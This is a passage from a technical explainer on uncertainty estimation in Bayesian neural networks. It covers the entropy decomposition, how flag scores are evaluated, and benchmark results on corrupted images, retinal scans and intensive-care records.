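In a hypothetical model with two features, both weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 when there is little data, and a typical molecule has features (1, 1). The prediction then has a standard deviation of 0.071. With more data, the weights have standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.20, so their average rises to 0.11, but a typical molecule now has features (1.4, 0.1). The prediction's standard deviation drops to 0.034 because nearly all of the prediction now comes through the more precise weight. Choi and colleagues saw the features shift towards the precise weights in this way as the data grew.

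The loose weights were probably drifting back to the prior, which had a standard deviation of 1, as weights that hardly affect the fit tend to do. Consistent with this, the divergence from the prior fell as the data grew, but Choi and colleagues say that their observations do not establish why the weights widened. The results do not contradict the classical theorems showing that exact posteriors narrow with more data, because those theorems concern a fixed model. Here the posterior was a mean-field approximation over one layer, and training also changed the features fed into that layer.

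Choi and colleagues then altered the match between large features and precise weights. Penalties that weakened the match made the predictions more uncertain and less accurate. They also changed the overall size of the features, so the test does not isolate one cause. Rewarding the match reduced the spread of the predictions without changing the average error. The remaining spread followed the density of the training data more closely, which is useful. But if a change to the training objective can shrink the stated uncertainty without improving the predictions, the size of the spread is weak evidence of reliability until someone has checked it against real errors.

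### Splitting the entropy

For classifiers, the standard measure of disagreement comes from information theory. The entropy of a prediction $p$, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes, it peaks at 1 bit when the probabilities are 50–50. (Semantic entropy, a score for language models, applies the same formula to groups of answers that share a meaning.)

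Now draw $S$ networks, and let $p_s$ be the prediction of network $s$ and $\bar p$ the average of them all. The total entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} H(p_s) + I.$$

The first part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The second, $I$, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network. It equals the average KL divergence of the individual predictions from $\bar p$, so it is zero only if all the networks return the same probabilities. Researchers usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the split is standard in selective prediction, out-of-distribution detection and active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next.

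The table works it out for four networks and two classes, A and B.

| Probability of A from each network | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two rows give numbers for the earlier example of a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. *JUCAL* (2026) compares the first case to several doctors who each say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis, and the second to doctors who are all sure but disagree about which disease it is.

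If the right answer is B and all four networks give A a probability of 0.99, the total entropy is 0.08 and the mutual information is zero. Neither value would change if A were right, so no formula applied to these four predictions can detect the error.

Disagreement also misses errors on inputs that are inherently ambiguous. If two classes are equally likely for an input, a classifier will get it wrong half the time, but networks that all return 0.5 have zero mutual information. Total entropy would still flag the input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that when an agent has to make a decision anyway, the source of its uncertainty might be irrelevant. That seems right for catching errors, though the source matters more for deciding whether to collect more training data.

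A single network can compute the entropy of its own predictions. The extra networks help on inputs where they disagree, because any one of them alone would have given its answer 99% probability and triggered no warning.

Some systems use the variance of the sampled probabilities instead. For small differences between networks the two measures are closely related. An expansion in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) weights the variance of each class's probability by one over its average, which gives

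$$I \approx \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p_k}$$

in bits. A small average probability therefore magnifies the variance. With two classes, a standard deviation of half a percentage point contributes about 25 times as much mutual information around an average of 1% as around 50%. That helps if the rare class is a tumour. It is a nuisance if the class is unimportant and its probability merely jitters.

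### Scores from a handful of networks

The split is exact for the sampled networks, but people want to know about the posterior those networks came from. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members because each takes a lot of computation to train. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, uses ten.

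With only a few networks sampled from the posterior, the estimated mutual information is too low on average. Suppose there are two classes, and half the posterior gives the first a probability of 0.99 while the other half gives it 0.01. The true mutual information is then 0.92 bits. If we draw four networks at random, one time in eight all four agree and the estimate is zero. Half the time they split three to one, and the estimate is 0.74 bits. The average over all possible draws is 0.71 bits. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) also gives an upper limit. The mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or of the number of networks, whichever is smaller, so four networks can give at most 2 bits even with a thousand classes.

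Christensen and colleagues also found that small samples make the two parts hard to separate when predictions are confident. Suppose three networks return exactly 1 for class A and the fourth returns 0.9. The only uncertainty comes from one network differing from the rest, but the split assigns 0.12 bits to average entropy and 0.05 to mutual information. No set of four two-class predictions with the same total has higher mutual information.

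This matters for larger models, whose predictions tend to be more confident. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters, and mutual information fell to about 20% of the total entropy in the largest. Using more networks raised that share. They consider the geometry of small samples one of several causes of the decline. A threshold tuned on a small model would probably flag too few inputs on a large one, but the score may still rank inputs sensibly. Detection of out-of-distribution images improved as the models grew.

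A correction that recomputes the entropy with each network left out in turn reduces the downward bias. It needs no further forward passes, but it is only approximate when there are few networks.

### Does the split mean what people take it to mean?

Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, whereas epistemic uncertainty should mean ignorance. If a learner has no information about an input, so that its sampled probabilities for A are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the networks return 0 and half return 1, even though that split excludes every probability in between.

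They also think epistemic uncertainty should stay the same if all the probabilities move up or down together. Mutual information doesn't. Probabilities spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 give 0.04 bits, but from 0.6 to 1 they give 0.07. (Wimmer and colleagues print 0.08 for the range from 0.45 to 0.85, but that works out at 0.043, so their own example is weaker than it looks.)

One response is to change the measure. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) develops measures that treat each class separately. The variance version splits $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ into the average of $p_s(1-p_s)$ and the variance of $p_s$. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this version on the grounds that it avoids the violations Wimmer and colleagues identified. The variance fixes the problem with shifts, but it still scores conflict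 higher than ignorance, since an equal split between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25 and an even spread from 0 to 1 has a variance of 0.083.

This may not matter much for a warning. The ignorant learner and the divided one both have a total entropy of 1 bit, so a system that monitors total entropy will flag both.

A more practical worry is that the two parts may not separate in real networks. Average entropy is meant to measure noise in the data, so it should stay the same however many examples a network has seen. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on growing shares of two image collections and found that it fell in three cases out of four, so with fewer examples it had included ignorance as well as noise. They also trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons. In a deep ensemble, both parts rose. In a Laplace approximation, which fits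 a Gaussian around one trained network much as MacKay did, nearly all the increase was in mutual information. The polygons were equally unlike the training data in both cases, so how the uncertainty divides between the two parts depends partly on the method.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) measured the overlap on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. For all twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, the rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but they estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

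Mucsányi later helped to test this against known answers. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated new targets from known distributions over functions, with known noise, so that they could compute the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The true values had a rank correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the estimates from deep ensembles and 0.50 for those from Monte Carlo dropout, so these methods added little or no correlation beyond what was really there. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, measured this way, entanglement is less severe than the 2024 results implied.

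That reply covers only regression, though, where a network can output an estimate of the noise alongside its prediction. A classifier has to work out both parts of the uncertainty from one set of probabilities, and the geometry Christensen and colleagues describe links those parts. The ImageNet correlations probably still stand for classifiers.

Some of the fault may lie with the approximate posteriors rather than the split. In a two-class toy problem in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave the cleanest separation between overlapping classes and missing data. Results are mixed for approximations that need less computation. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained a small transformer to infer an arithmetic rule from examples in its input, and drew its weights from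 a variational posterior fitted with the optimiser IVON. Mutual information dropped sharply in the settings where the model generalised to new problems, so a drop can signal success without labels. But when they replaced some of the example answers with random ones, both parts of the uncertainty rose, although they had expected mainly epistemic uncertainty to rise.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that mutual information is only the model's own estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, though people often describe it as that amount itself. The estimate depends on simulating future data, which a model with little data does badly. In simple models where they could compute the right value, the estimate was often far off. It was closer to how much the next observation would reveal about the weights, which would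 explain why mutual information works well for choosing which examples to label even though it forecasts long-run uncertainty poorly. They warn that uncertainty alone "is not a reliable indicator of whether we can trust a model".

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, defend the split by deriving it from something more basic. They let the model generate answers from its own predictions and score those answers by how improbable they are under the true distribution $p$. The expected score is

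$$\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p) + I + \frac{1}{S}\sum_s H(p_s).$$

The result contains the two familiar parts, mutual information and average entropy, plus a bias term that compares the averaged prediction with the truth. If the true probability of A is 0.01, the four networks from earlier that all give it 0.99 have zero mutual information, an average entropy of 0.08 bits and a bias of 6.5 bits. The bias is by far the largest term, but nobody can compute it without knowing the truth. Alamri and colleagues therefore give the two-part split a stronger justification, but in doing so they agree with Bickford Smith and colleagues that it is incomplete.

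Wizgall and colleagues found the same gap in experiments. For every method they tested, the epistemic score tracked the spread of functions still plausible given the data more closely than it tracked the predictor's expected excess error, which includes bias.

### Judging a score

The theory does not guarantee that a score will find errors, so we have to test the score on labelled examples. Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, and we sort them from most disagreement to least. The first and third are wrong, and the other eight are right.

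AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Here the error has the higher score in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and it doesn't change if errors become rarer, provided the scores of right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution.

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on the cases a system answers (risk) against the share of cases it answers (coverage), as the system declines its most uncertain cases first. In this example, the risk is 20% at full coverage. Declining the most uncertain case lowers it to 11%, and declining the top three lowers it to zero at 70% coverage. Some researchers plot accuracy instead of risk, which turns the curve upside down.

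The accuracy-coverage curve reflects how good the classifier is as well as how good the score is, and a method can do well on one but not the other. In the ImageNet tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, were considerably better than the rest at ranking errors above correct answers. But they also made more errors, and they lost their advantage on the accuracy-coverage curve. Most other methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary network's.

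Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The usual test groups predictions by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps. A classifier that assigns 99.9% confidence to every correct prediction and 99% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, but if a fifth of its predictions are wrong, it is badly overconfident. A classifier that is wrong 2% of the time and assigns 98% confidence to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help in choosing which predictions to check.

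Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number fitted to held-out data. On ImageNet, it barely changed how well confidence ranked errors but greatly reduced the calibration error. Mutual information isn't a probability of error, so a user can't interpret a score of 0.3 bits without labelled data on how often predictions with that score are wrong.

Many papers instead test whether a score separates familiar inputs from out-of-distribution ones. This doesn't require labeling which predictions are wrong, but the result depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used their epistemic scores to pick out red ones. A deep ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.97, in the middle of a strong group of methods. When the researchers compared only reds and whites equally far from the training data, the ensemble's AUROC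 fell to 0.67, which was now the highest of any method. Methods that had beaten it before were close to guessing. A score can also correctly flag a red wine as unfamiliar when the model's prediction for it is good.

### Why most flags can be false

An AUROC says nothing about how often a flag will be correct, because that depends on how common errors are. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of its predictions. A threshold on the disagreement catches 80% of the errors and also flags 10% of the correct answers. Out of 10,000 predictions:

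| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Right | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Only 14% of the flags point to a real error, even though the score is good. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, these rates would correspond to an AUROC of 0.93.

The flags are still useful. The 1,140 flagged predictions include 160 errors, while the same number chosen at random would include about 23. The error rate among unflagged predictions is 0.45%, compared with 2% overall. If reviewers correct every error they see, reviewing the flagged predictions is worthwhile as long as preventing one error is worth more than about seven reviews.

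A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more errors. On the same bell curves, a threshold that flags only 1% of correct answers would catch 42% of the errors. Reviewers would have much less to check, with 84 true flags and 98 false ones, but 116 errors would go unflagged. Only a score that better separates errors from correct answers can reduce both false alarms and missed errors at once.

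The ratio of false flags to true ones rises as errors become rarer. If one prediction in 10,000 were wrong, the original threshold would produce about 1,250 false flags for every error it caught, and reviewers who see that many false alarms may stop looking carefully. If a fifth of predictions were wrong, it would produce 1,600 true flags and 800 false ones per 10,000 predictions. Distribution shift often makes errors more common, which should make each flag more likely to be correct. But it can also change the scores themselves, so the threshold may no longer flag 80% of errors and 10% of correct predictions, and benchmarks have to measure both rates again on shifted data.

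## How well the score tracked errors in image, text and medical models

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues trained models on images, text and advertising data, then altered the inputs step by step and checked whether the models' confidence fell along with their accuracy. Their comparison is a standard reference for uncertainty under distribution shift. Studies of retinal scans come closer to how a hospital would use a warning, because they measure how many mistakes remain after the least certain cases go to a doctor.

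### Corrupted images, newsgroup posts and advertisements

Ovadia and colleagues compared an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, and mean-field variational inference. They also tried applying dropout or variational inference only to the last layer, which takes less computation.

The researchers used different shifts for different kinds of data. Besides rotating and displacing digits, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at five strengths each, giving 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They trained a text model to sort posts from ten of the groups in the 20 Newsgroups collection, then tested it on posts from the other ten. None of the model's labels fit those posts, so its confidence should drop. For the last model, trained on 37 million examples from the advertising company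 Criteo to predict ad clicks, they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

Ovadia and colleagues took all their uncertainty scores from the averaged prediction, using either its confidence or its total entropy. They did not separately score disagreement among the individual predictions. Disagreement does raise total entropy, but we can't tell from the results whether mutual information, which measures disagreement alone, would have found the errors better.

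One of their measures was the Brier score. For each prediction, it adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities $p_k$ and the truth $t_k$, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others:

$$\sum_k (p_k - t_k)^2.$$

A fully confident answer gets a Brier score of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. Less confident mistakes score lower than 2, so with two classes, a model that gives the right one a probability of 40% scores 0.72. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a method can get the best score just by being right more often.

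On the digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered test set but by far the best Brier scores once the shift became severe. It was less confident than the other methods overall, and its high-confidence predictions were right more often than theirs, both of which a warning system needs.

The larger image collections gave a different ordering. The table shows medians across the corrupted test sets, and lower is better throughout.

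| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier score | CIFAR-10, calibration error | ImageNet, Brier score | ImageNet, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | no result | no result |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 0.106 |
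| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

Variational inference performed fairly well on CIFAR-10, especially under severe corruption. At the 75th percentile its Brier score was 0.604, which beat dropout (0.633) and temperature scaling (0.670) and came close to the ensemble (0.572). To get it to train, Ovadia and colleagues had to make only one layer in each block of the network variational, remove batch normalisation (a standard step that rescales the values inside a network), change the activation function and carefully tune the starting values. The comparison with the ordinary network therefore involves these changes as well as the difference in posteriors. They report that the method was difficult to get working on ImageNet and on LSTMs, the recurrent networks they used for text.

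Restricting variational inference to the last layer made it practical on ImageNet, but the resulting network did slightly worse than the ordinary one on both measures. This is probably because every sampled last layer receives the same features from the layers below. If blurring a picture of a dog makes its features resemble those of a cat, all the samples will tend to predict "cat".

Ensembles had the best Brier scores on both collections. Most of the benefit came from the first five members, though going up to 50 still helped a little. An ordinary network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or heavy corruption, so extra capacity alone does not explain the lead. Some of the lead does come from accuracy, since the ensembles also made the fewest mistakes on corrupted images. Dropout, by contrast, had a worse Brier score than the ordinary network on ImageNet,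 but less than half the calibration error.

In the newsgroup test, only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on posts from the unfamiliar groups. The two last-layer methods gave more confident wrong answers than the ordinary network did.

On the advertising data, variational inference did so poorly that Ovadia and colleagues left it out of their plots. The appendix gives its Brier score as 0.512 at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, while the ordinary network's rose from 0.353 to 0.409. About a quarter of the examples were clicks, so a model that always predicted "no click" with near certainty would score about 0.5 however the inputs changed. Training had probably produced a model close to that. Hinton and van Camp had found a similarly useless solution in 1993, with a network that ignored its inputs.

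Even the best method could make many errors with high confidence. In a further test on DNA sequences, classifiers learned to recognise ten groups of bacteria and were then given a mixture of those and 60 unfamiliar groups. The ensemble did best, but more than 35% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Which retinal scans should a doctor see?

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness if it isn't caught in time. Screening programmes photograph the retina, and a network can estimate the probability of disease from the photograph. In selective prediction, the clinic refers the most uncertain scans to a doctor and accepts the network's answers on the rest. If the uncertainty score didn't track errors, accuracy on the rest would stay the same however many scans the clinic referred.

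Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, tested this with Monte Carlo dropout. They tested disagreement directly by scoring each scan by the standard deviation of its sampled probabilities. For one healthy scan, the sampled probabilities of disease averaged 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the network correctly classified it as healthy. For another scan, the probabilities averaged 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and the network wrongly classified it as diseased.

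In detecting retinopathy of any severity, the network was right on about 87% of all scans. After it referred the most uncertain 20% to doctors, it was right on at least 90% of the rest. For 10,000 scans, that means about 1,300 errors in total and no more than 800 among the 8,000 scans the network keeps. The 2,000 referred scans would therefore include about 500 errors, compared with 260 if the clinic had picked them at random, but most of the errors would still be among the scans that doctors don't check.

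Leibig and colleagues also tested a network that had done well in a public competition and had dropout only in its final layers. They measured the AUROC of the diagnosis rather than of the warning score, meaning the chance that a diseased scan gets a higher probability of disease than a healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, referring 30% of scans raised this network's AUROC from 0.947 to 0.956. Their own network, with dropout after every convolutional layer, improved from 0.927 to 0.956. The competition network's smaller gain fits the poor results of last-layer methods in the 2019 comparison, although that network also had less room to improve.

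Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) added mean-field variational inference to these tests in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. They trained networks on scans from the United States, then tested them on other American scans and on scans from India, taken with different equipment and from a different population. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) extended this work in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, using a network about ten times as large. They also trained networks only on moderate or milder cases and tested them on severe ones.

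Both groups ranked scans by total entropy. Band and colleagues chose it because an ambiguous image and uncertain weights can each lead to a mistake. So neither group tested whether disagreement among a mean-field network's predictions alone can identify errors.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on all scans, then on the scans that remain after the most uncertain half go to a doctor.

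| Method | Filos and colleagues, US scans | Filos and colleagues, Indian scans | Band and colleagues, US scans | Band and colleagues, Indian scans | Band and colleagues, severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2 → 86.1 | 76.5 → 77.5 | 88.6 → 95.9 | 86.2 → 87.6 | 74.4 → 93.2 |
| Mean-field | 84.3 → 88.1 | 77.2 → 81.1 | 85.7 → 94.5 | 84.1 → 92.1 | 71.5 → 86.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 → 91.3 | 78.6 → 84.1 | 90.9 → 97.4 | 86.8 → 88.1 | 86.4 → 99.5 |
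| Deep ensemble | 84.6 → 89.9 | 78.8 → 84.3 | 90.3 → 97.2 | 87.5 → 92.4 | 74.5 → 89.8 |

The starting figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that always answered "healthy" would be right on the roughly 81% of American scans that show no sight-threatening disease.

In the American tests by Filos and colleagues, all four methods scored within half a point of each other before any scans were referred, so their gains are easy to compare. Referring half the scans added 1.9 points for the ordinary network, 3.8 for mean-field, 5.3 for the ensemble and 6.8 for dropout. Mean-field uncertainty was informative, but dropout gave better warnings with less effort. Mean-field was somewhat disadvantaged because it stores two numbers for each weight and Filos and colleagues held every network to about 2.5 million parameters, so the mean-field network had to be narrower.

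They contrast this with an earlier ranking based on small regression data sets with 4 to 16 inputs. Mean-field was near the top of that ranking and dropout was second to last. They argue that researchers who relied on such data sets would have put their effort into the wrong methods.

With the larger network, the ordinary softmax output also became a much stronger baseline, which weakens the case for sampling weights. On American scans it beat mean-field both before and after referral. Referral by softmax output raised accuracy by more than seven points here, whereas Leibig and colleagues had found no consistent improvement from it.

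### When the patients change

The ordering reversed on the scans from India. Mean-field had the lowest starting accuracy of the four methods in the tests by Band and colleagues, but it gained eight points from referral, while the ordinary network and dropout gained less than one and a half. With half of the 2,929 Indian scans referred, the ordinary network would make about 180 mistakes on the rest and the mean-field network about 115. The deep ensemble did as well as mean-field at this referral rate, and an ensemble of three mean-field networks did better than either, with 93.7% accuracy.

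Referring more scans to doctors made the difference clearer. With 70% of the Indian scans referred, the mean-field network was right on 92.7% of the rest. The ordinary network was right on 85.4%, slightly below its accuracy with no referral, so doctors would have examined about 2,050 scans without making its diagnoses any safer.

Diagnostic AUROC across all scans, the usual measure of quality, did not reveal the ordinary network's confident errors on the Indian scans. Its AUROC was higher on those scans (0.922) than on the American ones (0.874), and nearly every method met the British National Health Service's minimum standard on the Indian scans. Yet among the 30% of Indian scans on which the ordinary network was most confident, its AUROC was only 0.554. These included diseased eyes that it gave a near-zero probability of disease, which ranked them below almost every healthy eye. The corresponding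 AUROC for mean-field was 0.930.

Band and colleagues tested how well total entropy separated the Indian scans from American ones. Mean-field's AUROC was 0.51, which is close to guessing, so it did not do well by recognising the Indian scans as unfamiliar. The ordinary network and dropout both had an AUROC of 0.38. A figure below 0.5 means the unfamiliar scans tended to get *lower* entropy than the familiar ones. With a threshold set on American patients, these two methods would probably refer a smaller share of Indian patients than of American ones, even though they make more mistakes on the Indian patients.

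Dropout did far better on severe cases than the mean-field or ordinary network. Every scan in this test shows disease, so every error is a missed case. If half of the 3,524 scans were referred to a doctor, the mean-field network would miss about 230 severe cases among the rest, the ordinary network about 120 and dropout about 9. The first two figures vary considerably between training runs, so the gap between them is uncertain, but dropout's advantage is clear. Many of the mean-field network's mistakes had low entropy, so those scans would not have been referred.

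This test is also easier than clinical use would be, because it ranks severe cases only against each other. In a clinic, they would be mixed with healthy scans, and fewer than half of the severe cases might be uncertain enough for referral.

An ensemble using radial variational inference, a variant of mean-field, was the best method at recognising severe scans as unfamiliar and among the worst at diagnosing them. Its entropy separated severe scans from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.80, but it diagnosed only 54% of the severe scans correctly, and referring half of them raised that to only 58%.

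The radial method was meant to make mean-field training easier. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) traces part of the difficulty to how Gaussians behave in many dimensions. If a million independent weights each have a standard deviation of 0.01, almost every sample lies at a distance of about 10 from the mean, even though the mean is the most probable single point. Farquhar compares this thin shell to a soap bubble and argues that it makes the training gradients noisier. The radial method draws a random direction and a separate distance, so that samples stay much closer to the mean. In the tests by Band and colleagues, however, the radial network was right on only 74% of American scans, compared with 86% for plain mean-field, and its results varied a lot from run to run.

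### Why the retinopathy rankings disagree

Filos and colleagues found that dropout scored three points higher than mean-field variational inference on Indian scans after referring half of them. Band and colleagues found that it scored four points lower on scans from the same collection, so the patient population can't explain the difference.

Several differences between the two studies might explain why their results differed. The later study used a larger network of a different design and prepared the images differently. It drew five samples for each prediction, whereas the earlier one drew 100 for dropout. It also changed the mean-field objective by centring the prior on the variational posterior's own means, so that the divergence penalised only the standard deviations, and by giving the divergence less weight. These changes are reasonable ways to stabilise training, but they move the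 method away from Bayes by Backprop and may have contributed to its good result on Indian scans.

The choice of settings also had a large effect. For the results above, Band and colleagues chose learning rates and similar settings using only familiar scans. When they chose the settings again with some shifted scans in the validation set, but still none in the training set, accuracy on severe cases with no referral rose from 71.5% to 79.8% for mean-field and from 74.4% to 81.5% for the ordinary network. Mean-field's accuracy on familiar cases fell by about four points. A hospital may therefore gain more by collecting a few hundred labelled scans from its own patients than by switching between these two methods.

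Local scans would also help set the threshold, since none of these scores guarantees how many errors it will let through. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* makes this criticism of approximate Bayesian methods and proposes conformal prediction instead, which returns a set of possible grades for each scan. It uses labelled examples to make the set large enough to include the right grade at a chosen rate. The standard guarantee assumes that new patients resemble those in the labelled examples, so it would not hold after a move from American to Indian scans without new labels.

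### Patients unlike those in the records

Hospital records are a harder test than images, because an unfamiliar patient may differ from the others only in how ordinary measurements are combined. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, used two large American databases of intensive-care patients. They trained models to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether a patient would die in hospital, then tested whether the models' uncertainty could identify kinds of patients missing from the training data. Their methods included Bayes by Backprop, dropout and several kinds of ensemble, and their scores included entropy and mutual information.

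The first test simulated gross data errors by multiplying one feature at a time by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as might happen if someone entered a value in the wrong units. For most methods, uncertainty fell as the values became more extreme, until it was worse than random guessing at identifying the corrupted records.

A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose each sampled network computes a patient's risk from one measurement $x$ as

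$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wx}},$$

and the sampled values of $w$ are 1, 2 and 3. At $x = 0.5$, the networks return 62%, 73% and 82%, so they disagree to some extent. At $x = 50$, all three return practically 100%. The disagreement has vanished and so has the entropy. It would survive only if some of the sampled weights were negative, so that the networks disagreed about whether a high value is dangerous at all. Ulmer and colleagues give a similar explanation for larger networks. A classifier divides its inputs into regions that extend far beyond the data, and averaging several classifiers widens the uncertain strips between regions without removing the confident areas outside them.

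Bayes by Backprop was one of the few exceptions in this test, but Ulmer and colleagues suspect this was because it had fitted the data so poorly that its sampled networks were unusually varied. Its AUROC for predicting deaths in one of the databases was 0.63, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary network and 0.84 for logistic regression, a far simpler model. Disagreement among such networks may reveal a corrupted record, but their predictions are too inaccurate to be much use.

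The researchers then left whole groups of patients out of training, such as people with epilepsy, people with thyroid disorders or all emergency admissions. Newborns were the only group that the methods could reliably recognise as unfamiliar. Two models built to detect unusual inputs also struggled, though less badly. Many of the groups differed from the other patients on a large share of the features but still overlapped with those patients in the data, so the uncertainty scores are only partly at fault.

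Failing to flag an unfamiliar group of patients does more harm when the predictions for that group are poor. Missing emergency admissions could do considerable harm, because an ordinary network trained without them predicted their deaths with an AUROC of only 0.74, and its uncertainty gave almost no sign that they were unfamiliar. (Emergency patients made up 87% of that database, so leaving them out also left much less training data.) But ordinary networks trained on either database predicted deaths in the other with an AUROC of 0.87, so an alarm for every patient from the other database would have wasted the doctors' time. Newborns, the only group that stood out as unfamiliar, also most needed a warning. The ordinary network's AUROC for them was 0.35, so it tended to rank survivors as being at higher risk than those who died.

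### Whether the 2019 ordering has held

Deep ensembles performed best in most of the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, but not consistently in later studies. On scans of severe retinal disease, dropout beat the ensemble by almost ten points after half the cases had been referred to a doctor. Ensembles also had no consistent lead in the ImageNet tests by Mucsányi and colleagues or the wine tests by Wizgall and colleagues.

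Neither of those studies repeats the 2019 tests, so they don't show where a modern variational method would rank on corrupted images. Approximating the posterior more closely might not help, since even HMC can do badly on such images. But variational inference did poorly in 2019 partly because of problems in training, and optimisers such as VOGN and IVON have since made training on ImageNet practical.

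## What the variational approximation loses

Even when training goes smoothly, networks sampled from a variational posterior can agree where networks sampled from the exact posterior would disagree. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) gives two conditions for avoiding this. The chosen family of distributions, such as mean-field Gaussians, must contain a good approximation, and training must select it. An approximation counts as good if its predictions resemble those of the exact posterior, even if its distribution over weights does not. Changing the objective or the optimiser may help when training misses a good approximation, but if the family doesn't contain one, only a different family or a different network will help.

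A variational family may contain no good approximation to the posterior. A simple example is the model that predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Suppose there is one training example, with input (1, 1) and answer 2. The noise in the answer has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the standard deviation of the prediction under the exact posterior and under the mean-field Gaussian that minimises the KL divergence.

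| Input | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training input | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| (1, 0), an unfamiliar input | 0.71 | 0.10 |

In the exact posterior, $w_2$ falls whenever $w_1$ rises, so both can vary widely without spoiling the fit. The mean-field approximation makes the weights independent, so a change in one isn't offset by the other, and each has to stay within a narrow range. As a result, it slightly overstates the uncertainty at the training input, (1, 1), and understates it by a factor of seven at (1, 0), which wasn't in the training data. No other choice of independent spreads would fix this, because the variance at (1, 1) is the sum of the two weights' variances and so can never be smaller than the variance at (1, 0), which comes from $w_1$ alone.

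### Gaps between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues proved a related limit for neural networks. It concerns in-between uncertainty, which rises in a gap between two regions where the network has data and is confident. A temperature map based on two groups of weather stations with none between them has such a gap.

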